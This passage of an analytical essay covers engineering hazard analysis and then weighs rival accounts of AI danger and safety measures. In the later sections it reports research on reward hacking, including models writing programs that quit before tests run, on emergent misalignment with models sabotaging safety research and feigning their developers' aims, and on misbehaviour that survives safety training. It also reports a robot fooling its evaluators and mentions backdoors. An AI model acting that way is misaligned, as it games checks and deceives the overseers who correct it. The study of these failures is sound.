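*Challenger*'s engineers could ask for a delay because they already suspected the seals. Engineers designing something new often have no such suspicion, so they search the plans for hazards before anyone runs the machine. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, notes that chemical companies had done such searches voluntarily for over 30 years, and that US regulations had required them for some dangerous processes since the early 1990s.

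### Three ways to search a tank

Suppose a factory heats a liquid chemical in a closed tank. A pump feeds the liquid in, steam in a coil halfway up the tank heats it, and a stirrer keeps the temperature even. A controller reads a thermometer near the bottom and opens or closes the steam valve. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve lets vapour out.

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team takes each part of the process and combines what should happen there with a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". The team uses these words to examine departures from the plan and their possible consequences, as Miller explains in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The results for the tank might begin like this:

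| Guide word | Departure from the plan | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No liquid enters | The pump stops | The coil heats an almost empty tank |
| More | Too much steam enters the coil | The valve sticks open | The liquid boils and the pressure rises |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back up the feed pipe | The pump stops while the tank is under pressure | Hot chemical reaches the storage drum |
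| Other than | The wrong liquid enters | Someone mislabels a drum | Two chemicals react |

A team can ask whether a liquid could flow backwards without knowing much about tanks. But someone on the team has to know what a hot chemical would do in a storage drum, or the team will get the answer wrong.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a procedure. The team lists the ways each one can fail and works out what would follow. A thermometer might stick at a low reading, so that the controller keeps heating a tank that is already too hot. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect it would be. If the stuck thermometer scores 9, 3 and 8, its *risk priority number* is 9 × 3 × 8, or 216. As *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains, teams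 choose a cut-off and try to reduce the risks above it.

The multiplication is hard to justify. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores only rank failures, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity, both come to 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, report that a cancer centre scored treating the wrong patient at 40 and misaligning one radiotherapy session by less than 5 mm at 252. The low score for the wrong patient partly reflects good identity checks, but a team that worked down the list in order would still deal with the small misalignment long before the mistaken identity.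 Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried a ranking that puts severity first.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) partly to anticipate accidents in which no component fails. Analysts look at each person or device that controls something and ask when a command would be dangerous. Harm may come from giving the command, withholding it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late.

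Suppose an operator switches off the tank's stirrer to take a sample, as the instructions allow. The liquid below the coil stays cool, so the controller keeps the steam on while the liquid above the coil overheats, even though the thermometer and valve are working correctly. An FMEA team might have considered a broken stirrer and added an alarm for motor faults, but that alarm would not sound when someone switched the motor off on purpose. An STPA team would ask when it is dangerous to supply steam, and could have the controller shut the valve whenever the stirrer is off. A HAZOP team could find the same problem by considering "no stirring", so the methods differ partly in which questions they make routine.

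All three methods begin with a description of the system, and the team can easily define the system too narrowly. AIChE's list of ten common omissions includes overlooking where a relief valve discharges. The valve on this tank might prevent an explosion by blowing hot vapour across a walkway.

### How much do the searches miss?

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check these searches against, so researchers compare the searches with each other. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues did this in a London service for patients taking warfarin, an anti-clotting drug that requires regular blood tests. Five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA. Another five, with the same mix of jobs, used the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Both groups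 worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service.

The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two. Only 16 of the 72 fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and another 14 partially matched one. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match, and seven of them, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

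Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With partial matches counted as half, the SWIFT group found about 32% of the FMEA group's risks. If it also found 32% of all the risks, and it found 61, the total would be about 190. The two groups together found roughly 110, so there would be about 80 that neither noticed.

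That estimate is probably too low. It assumes that every risk is equally easy to notice, but if both groups noticed the obvious ones, their lists overlap more and the estimated total is smaller. Both groups also relied on a diagram that covered only what the service itself controlled. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, yet both lists largely omitted these risks. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Although the clinic takes blood, neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety.

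Because only one small group used each method, the study can't show whether the difference came from the methods or the people. Either way, a planner who relies on a single search will miss a lot. Yet of the 62 radiotherapy studies in the *Systematic review*, 49 used only one method.

A harder test is to write the list first and then see what goes wrong. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The team started with a list of 23 ways in which standard radiotherapy could fail. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports of problems, of which 133 were relevant to the list. Of those, 91 (68%) matched a failure on it. The other 42 led the team to 16 failures that it had left out. For instance, a clerk who mistypes a birthday can create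 a second record for someone who has already had radiation. The team scored the new failures about as high for risk as the original 23, so the ones it had missed weren't all trivial.

The 68% makes the list look better than it was. One listed failure, in which an organ that needed protection was missing from the plan or wrongly outlined, accounted for 68 reports. The reports covered 11 kinds of failure that were on the list and 16 that were not. Staff reported problems by choosing from buttons that showed the listed failures, which may have nudged them towards a match. Only six of the 304 reports described events that had made care worse, so the figures may not hold for serious accidents.

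Two British studies compared teams' lists of possible failures with incidents from earlier years, which the teams could have looked up. In both studies, the lists missed more than a third of the incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team had listed the failures behind 25 of 38 radiotherapy incidents. Most of the rest were delays or scheduling problems, but one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Shebl and colleagues found that two hospital teams analysing the use of two antibiotics had listed 13 of 22 incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' own records.

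Kaszniak, who worked for the US Chemical Safety Board, used the Board's investigations of chemical accidents to show how badly conducted analyses leave hazards undetected or unappreciated. Because these cases come from accidents, they can't show how often the searches fail, and neither can the famous medical failures. The hospital figures are more useful for that. They also suggest that the searches are worth doing, since Gilmore and Rowbottom's took only about 30 hours of staff time. But a hospital that guarded only against the failures on its list would have had no specific protection against about a third of the reported problems.

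### Protection against hazards nobody listed

Engineers also use measures that don't depend on a complete list of hazards. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles of safety engineering and sorts them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Many of these can protect against hazards nobody has identified, but they require other knowledge.

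Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of containing it, for example by replacing a flammable chemical with one that doesn't burn. The designer then doesn't need to foresee every way a fire could start. But the replacement may have its own dangers, as chlorofluorocarbons did when they replaced toxic and flammable coolants in refrigerators.

A *safety factor* is the ratio between the load that would make something fail and the highest load engineers expect. With a factor of two, the tank's wall can withstand twice the highest expected pressure. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) gives five reasons for the extra strength: loads may be heavier than expected, materials may be weaker, the theory may be imperfect, something may fail in an unknown way, and people make mistakes. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on loads and materials, although they have few data on the extremes.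 They can't easily correct a calculation for the chance that it is wrong, but a thicker wall may help even then.

A safety factor still depends on engineers picking the right thing to strengthen. As Hansson notes, each one typically guards against a particular kind of failure, so a part may need one factor against bending permanently and another against cracking under repeated loads. A thicker wall doesn't protect against vapour from the relief valve. If the thicker tank does burst, it will do so at a higher pressure and more violently. People may also use up the margin, as drivers did when they got better brakes and then drove faster or braked later.

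Several barriers in a row can protect people even if one fails for a reason nobody foresaw. Hansson describes Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails, the clay and the rock may still hold the waste.

Suppose the tank has three barriers, and each fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But if a power cut would disable all three, and there is a power cut in one emergency out of a thousand, the chance of losing them all is about one in a thousand. A fourth barrier on the same power supply would make almost no difference. Similarly, an alarm and an automatic cut-off that rely on the same thermometer are little better than one barrier. The engineers don't need to know what will overheat the tank to protect it, but they need to know what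 their barriers have in common. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on complex systems with closely linked parts, and warns that their chance of failure may rise in ways nobody can calculate.

The *Titanic*'s builders relied too heavily on one barrier. The hull had sixteen compartments designed to be watertight, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. Because people thought the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and about 1,500 died when it sank in 1912. Hansson imagines a new ship calculated to be so safe that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would include them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong.

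A hypothetical example supports his view. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the real chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The cost of lifeboats per life saved falls from a billion dollars to about ten million, which is roughly what US agencies consider worth spending. The case for a second set of lifeboats is weaker, and for a third weaker still, so engineers need some idea of how often such calculations are wrong to know when to stop adding them.

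Some devices put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go of it, whether the driver has fallen asleep, fainted or jumped out. Its designers didn't have to predict why a driver would let go, but they did have to assume that a stopped train is safe, which isn't true in a burning tunnel.

Planners can also avoid steps they can't undo. The factory could try a new chemical in a small tank and keep the old process running until the results are in. This doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, but it works only if the harm appears in time to reverse the step and there is a safe alternative to return to. The families in Bangladesh could stop using their wells at any time, but many had been drinking arsenic for years by the time the harm appeared, and the ponds they would have returned to still carried germs.

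Governments have to prepare for a much wider range of dangers than a factory does. *The Rise of Resilience* (2010) describes preventing rare catastrophes as traditionally a job for national governments, which have to act under deep uncertainty. In *all-hazards planning*, officials prepare what most disasters require instead of writing a separate plan for each. A flood, an earthquake and an explosion at the factory would all require warnings, ambulances, hospital beds and places to sleep.

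This works as long as different disasters call for the same response. Gathering people in a school hall is sensible after a flood but spreads infection during an epidemic. People near a poisonous gas leak may be safer indoors with the windows shut than on the road. Officials can use the same radios and ambulances for all these emergencies, but they need to know which one they are dealing with before they tell people to leave home.

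### Recovering from harm instead of predicting it

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments put too much effort into predicting harm, and some people now apply his argument to AI. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, contrasts *anticipation*, which means preventing harm, with *resilience*, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur.

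Wildavsky argued that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. People who try to guard against all of them use up money and effort that they will need when something surprises them. If they also refuse to try anything until someone has proved it safe, they lose the chance to learn from mistakes. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. For energy, he recommended guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping a variety of sources, so that if one had problems, the others would still work.

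Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. According to Short's review, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, he thought they should rely more on resilience, because preventive measures may do more harm than good.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky say in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know "what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse". Resilience instead needs resources that are useful in many kinds of trouble, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and the ability to organise.

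For prevention, this comes close to the strong claim and is wrong for similar reasons. The British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice without knowing what scurvy was. A thick wall can protect workers from a pressure surge that nobody predicted. Wildavsky's standard suits measures designed for one particular hazard, but many precautions aren't. Lifeboats don't fit his division, since people install them in advance but use them to survive a sinking, whatever caused it.

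Short also objected to Wildavsky's inference that, because society keeps getting safer, the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that scientists had discovered many of the hazards by careful monitoring, and that governments that did more to anticipate harm than Wildavsky wanted deserve some of the credit for better health. He also thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to who gets hurt. Wildavsky held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, but the people who suffer from a failed experiment may not be the ones who benefit from what others learn.

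Short's most serious objection was that industrial damage to the natural world might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Trial and error requires survivors who can learn from the error and have enough resources to try again. If each of a hundred experiments had a 1% chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37%. Learning from small failures along the way would improve that chance only if it made later experiments safer.

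Wildavsky partly accepted this. In the 1979 letter he said that relying entirely on resilience would overload people's ability to respond, and according to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The disagreement is therefore largely about which harms people could recover from. Planners have to judge that before the harm happens, so even a policy of resilience requires them to know roughly how bad the danger could get and how quickly they would notice it, though not how it would start.

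## Do rival accounts of the danger from AI call for opposite precautions?

People who plan for advanced AI disagree about what would cause harm and which harms society could recover from. Some of their precautions suit several accounts of the danger, but others may make the danger worse if the planner has misjudged it.

### Four accounts of the danger

Some people mainly fear *misuse*, the deliberate use of AI to do great harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released poison gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and AI could give groups like it the skills they lack. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidates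 for chemical weapons.

Others fear *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. A far more capable system might deceive people about more serious matters, or try to gain power because power is useful for almost any goal. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and will then become so capable that today's arguments about what it can't do won't matter.

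Races and concentrated power can be dangerous even if AI systems do what their owners want. Companies or countries afraid of falling behind may skimp on safety, and the winner may gain more power than anyone else can check. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he fears that autocracies will use swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda against their own citizens. Quartz counts five kinds of risk in the essay, including AI systems that act on their own, misuse by individuals and economic disruption, and points out that Amodei is helping to lead the race he warns about.

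In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They worry less about catastrophic misalignment, which they consider by far the most speculative danger, than about accidents and social harms such as entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance. They argue that if a robot took "get paperclips as quickly as possible" literally and stole them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. That argument is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

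These accounts can all be partly true, and each describes a different path to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that can help someone make them, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass death. Planners often call such an account a *threat model*, but Chin avoids the term because some paths have no attacker. Chin suggests checking customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse, and analysing the causes of failures to prevent accidents. A company can do both, but precautions conflict when a measure that blocks one path opens another.

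### Publishing a model's weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it run. Anyone who has them can copy the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. A company that keeps the weights private can still sell access over the internet, and can change or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

Publishing the weights of a very capable model looks reckless to people who fear terrorists. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that anyone with a model's weights can remove most of its safety features for a few hundred dollars. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent about as much to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if several research groups have similar models, the least cautious group decides for everyone whether to publish, because nobody can take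 back published weights.

The answer may change if the feared attacker is a government. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) said that military programmes probably account for most of the worst biological weapons. A government with such a programme will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes model weights, while publishing them would help everyone else prepare a defence. So even people who agree that the danger is the misuse of AI to make biological weapons can disagree about publishing.

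On the misalignment account, publishing a dangerous system could put it beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, although they generally favour openness. They also note that publishing a model has the benefit of letting researchers outside the big companies study it closely.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control AI, so it should reduce the danger of concentrated power. Its effect on an AI race is less clear, because it also helps competitors catch up, which may make the leader hurry.

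If the main dangers are accidents and social harms, the case for publishing models is stronger. When many products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model makes them all vulnerable, just as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend that policymakers cautiously encourage open models while preparing to change course. But a government that changes course can stop only later releases, because models already published cannot be recalled.

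### Five measures compared

Secrecy about research raises similar problems. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some findings only with people who build safeguards, if those findings would also help others build more dangerous systems. They add that this will often be a mistake because it makes the findings harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that secrecy can contain already widespread knowledge, and think more transparency reduces risk whichever account of the danger is right.

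Some people who fear misalignment help a developer stay ahead because they consider it careful. Nielsen grants that this makes sense if the main problem is keeping control of AI. But if the main problem is how much destructive power AI gives people, he thinks helping the developer brings that power sooner and concentrates it in a few companies. A careful company can get ahead without special help. Waymo, which runs self-driving cars and has a reputation for caution, overtook its more aggressive rival Cruise, partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence.

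Slowing development would give people who work on safeguards more time. It could also delay defensive tools, and the usual ways of slowing it, such as licences and limits on computer chips, would leave fewer companies in the market. Its effect on a race depends on who slows down. Hendrycks and colleagues propose international coordination, which could let rivals slow down together. *AI is not normal technology* warns that Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up attacks.

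*Alignment training*, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, has made chatbots less likely to give harmful or biased answers, but it could also make AI more useful to a dictator. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures in general could make an eventual disaster worse.

The table shows what these writers expect each measure to do if a given account is right. "Disputed" means that they disagree, or that one of them expects both serious benefits and serious harms.

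| Measure | Misuse | Misalignment | Races and concentrated power | Accidents and social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Disputed: Nielsen, Ngo | Harms: Narayanan and Kapoor | Helps against concentrated power: Narayanan and Kapoor | Helps: Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Secrecy about research | Disputed: Guest and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor | Disputed: Guest and colleagues | Harms: Narayanan and Kapoor | Harms: Narayanan and Kapoor |
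| Helping a careful developer stay ahead | Harms: Nielsen | Helps: Nielsen | Harms: Nielsen | Harms: Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Slowing development | Disputed: Nielsen, Narayanan and Kapoor | Helps: Guest and colleagues | Disputed: Hendrycks and colleagues, *AI is not normal technology* | Harms: Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Alignment training | Disputed: Guest and colleagues, Nielsen | Disputed: Guest and colleagues, Cappelen and colleagues | Harms: Guest and colleagues | Helps: Narayanan and Kapoor |

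None of the five measures clearly helps under every account of the danger. But most of the entries rest on argument, so they are much weaker evidence that a precaution can backfire than the death counts for flecainide or front sleeping.

### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Cappelen and colleagues imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk.

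The argument has four premises. First, there will be a serious AI failure, defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails this way, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be at that first failure. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

An example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year, and the harm from a failure is the square of its power. Without a safety measure, AI fails in year 3 and does 9 units of harm. The measure delays the failure until year 6, when it does 36 units. If the measure also has a chance of preventing failure altogether, that chance must be above 75% for the measure to reduce the expected harm.

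Someone who thinks safety is likely to succeed can therefore reject the argument. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety requires precision, which destruction doesn't. They also think that, although AI might help protect people, any balance between its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and one bad lapse would be enough for a disaster. These are reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they don't establish that a disaster is certain.

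The comparison also covers only the first failure. If the failure in year 3 doesn't stop anyone from building stronger AI, the one in year 6 may happen anyway. The total harm is then 45 without the safety measure and 36 with it. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack bigger.

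They answer that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with their reply to people who hope to learn from failures. There they say AI will probably advance too fast for anyone to apply the lessons in time. The argument is strongest if small disasters teach people a lot and safety measures prevent only the small ones.

A mild example may have occurred in 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, misbehaved in public. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make the problem less obvious. They suggest it may have been good that the company didn't, because the episode alerted people to misalignment and did little harm.

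The argument doesn't cover every precaution. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because doing so doesn't make the instruments more dangerous. They also accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, since a climber could grab one as she fell. So for each AI safety measure, planners can ask whether it only postpones failure or also limits the damage.

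### Could alignment work bring the danger sooner?

Nielsen thinks alignment work backfires by making AI more attractive to customers. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race for much more powerful systems.

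For this to increase the danger overall, three things must be true besides the commercial effect. The systems that come sooner must give people access to new means of destruction, perhaps including what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. Laws and institutions must adapt too slowly to cope. And alignment must fail to spread along with the technology, because armies and criminals will train their own versions with fewer restraints.

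Many readers objected that uncontrolled superintelligence would obviously be worse. Nielsen replies that he isn't in favour of it, but that control is only part of safety. He compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs some but can spoil her swimming by training only her arms. He admits he doesn't know what would work instead, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He recommends work that builds defences and better government across society over work that makes AI companies more powerful.

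Guest and colleagues agree that alignment can make AI more profitable, and that those profits pay for the next generation of systems. But they think technical insights from alignment research may add little to AI capabilities, because so many people are already trying to build more capable AI. They also think public funders can make alignment work highly beneficial by choosing projects that reduce large risks more than they improve products.

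In the essay, Amodei puts less weight on the commercial rewards. In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei writes that steering models has some commercial benefit, but that the race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the dangers of autonomous AI. He thinks legislation is the only solution. If he is right, companies will do too little of the alignment work that matters most, which is a reason for governments to pay for it.

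Even alignment work that doesn't speed anything up can backfire if it makes a system safe enough to sell but not safe enough for the public. Guest and colleagues call this the *dangerous valley*. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 100 in a disaster, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 10,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 0.2%. At 20%, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory, where it does no harm. If researchers reduce the chance to 5%, the developer releases it, and society has an expected net loss of 480. If they reduce it to 0.1%, society has an expected net gain of 10.

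A regulator who could block the release at a 5% risk would remove the problem without anyone having to give up alignment research. But the regulator would need a fair estimate of the risk, and alignment training may make that harder to get by teaching a system to look safe. Researchers have begun to test this possibility.

### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't choose between the accounts by estimating probabilities. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They don't expect compromise to work either, since concentrating control of AI may help against a superintelligence while making ordinary abuses of power worse. They recommend *resilience*, meaning preparing to limit the damage from unexpected trouble. This includes more preparation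 than Wildavsky's use of the word suggests.

"AI as Normal Technology" objects to *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier. If someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, the barrier fails, and people who relied on it will have few other defences. The paper argues that relying on the model itself to prevent misuse can backfire too. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Access to the user's personal data might help it judge, but would also give attackers more to steal. Email filters and staff training can stop the fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

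In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the writer Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson accepts much of their view of the economy but thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities that even its developers don't expect. He suggests this may justify extraordinary measures, such as banning the sale of dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can gain only a few months.

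Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs that anyone could download have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Defenders used them to fix their own systems, to which they had deeper access than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

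Biological threats may be harder to defend against than software flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. That seems sensible, although machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let people avoid the screening.

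A delay of a few months could also be worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. Their objection applies most strongly to restrictions that replace other defences, and much less to a short delay that hospitals and software companies use to fix their systems.

### Does it matter whether people or AI are in charge?

Ngo thinks planners overemphasize the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become able to act on their own, someone who wants to misuse one will simply give it a goal, and much of what happens next may look the same as if the system had chosen that goal itself.

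The technical work also overlaps. Developers can use many of the same tools to watch for dangerous behaviour by users and by AI systems. A system that behaves well until it sees a chance to seize power is hard to detect for the same reason as one with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in it. In both cases, an unusual input sets off behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. Ngo proposes planning against "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately, without first determining who leads them.

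This seems right for monitoring, security and most defences against attack, but is less convincing for alignment training. If an AI system is leading the coalition, better alignment might have prevented the trouble. But if a dictator is leading it, better alignment makes the AI more obedient to him, which is why Guest and colleagues want to keep powerful aligned systems away from malicious people.

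Ngo doesn't claim that the disagreements disappear, but he thinks the size of the feared group matters more than whether people or machines lead it. Those who fear small groups want fewer people to have access to powerful AI, while those who fear large companies and governments want more people to have it. This difference explains the dispute over publishing model weights better than the distinction between misuse and misalignment does.

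### Measures that suit several accounts

A precaution is more likely to work under rival accounts of the danger if it acts late, at a step that different paths to harm share. Screening DNA orders is one example, since the supplier doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI system is behind an order. But a government with its own laboratory can avoid the screening, and screening does nothing about job losses.

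Information about AI is useful whichever of the four accounts is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency rules for developers, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. These measures would reveal accidents and discrimination as well as signs of deception or misuse. They are also much more likely to help people find out which account is right than publishing weights or slowing development is.

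People with very different expectations of AI have agreed on some measures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint article by the two sides named in its title. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and its side expects radical change within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement. An AI-generated abstract in a bibliography entry for Kapoor (2025) lists the article's recommendations as including transparency, independent audits, better government monitoring and not letting AI control critical systems on its own. *AI is not normal technology* also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's account but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

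These measures may still not be enough. If Nielsen is right about recipes for ruin, DNA suppliers can't screen for one that nobody has discovered yet. If the AI Futures Project is right about how capable AI will become, it may get past defences that would stop any human attacker. People who accept either account can support every measure on the list and still want to restrict or slow AI, though others think doing so would cause harm.

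Keeping a model's weights private is also easier to reverse than publishing them, because a company can publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. This favours keeping the weights of a possibly dangerous model private while people are unsure, as long as they use the time to learn more. The advantage shrinks if the wait is long, because a few companies may by then have gained power that is almost as hard to take away.

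## What have tests shown about AI safety measures aimed at the wrong danger?

Researchers have tested a few safety measures on real models. They usually train the model to misbehave first, so they know what the fault is and can see how a measure affects it. A developer with a new model doesn't know in advance what its faults are.

### Safety training that worked only in conversation

In reinforcement learning, developers often use a program instead of people to score a model's work. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model asked to write a working program might instead write one that quits before the tests begin, so no test can fail.

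*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that models that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved more widely, even though such cheating looks like a fault in the model's programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*.

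MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks on its own.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave in particular settings. Safety training weakens the first but may leave much of the second. They showed the difference by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. When the questions mentioned the maritime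 industry or a fishing trip, 4.3% and 8.7% of its answers, respectively, were misaligned, though neither question was about food.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then gave it 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, it answered ordinary questions well. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though only 0.41% of the total.

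That rate is tiny, and the extra training reduced misbehaviour in both settings, so it didn't backfire as flecainide did. But a developer could make a similar mistake to the cardiologists, who treated a warning sign and took its disappearance as proof of success. Someone who tests a model only in conversation may conclude that the training has worked and let the model run on its own. Dubiński and colleagues think a developer who doesn't know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess which settings will trigger the fault.

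### Telling a model that it may cheat

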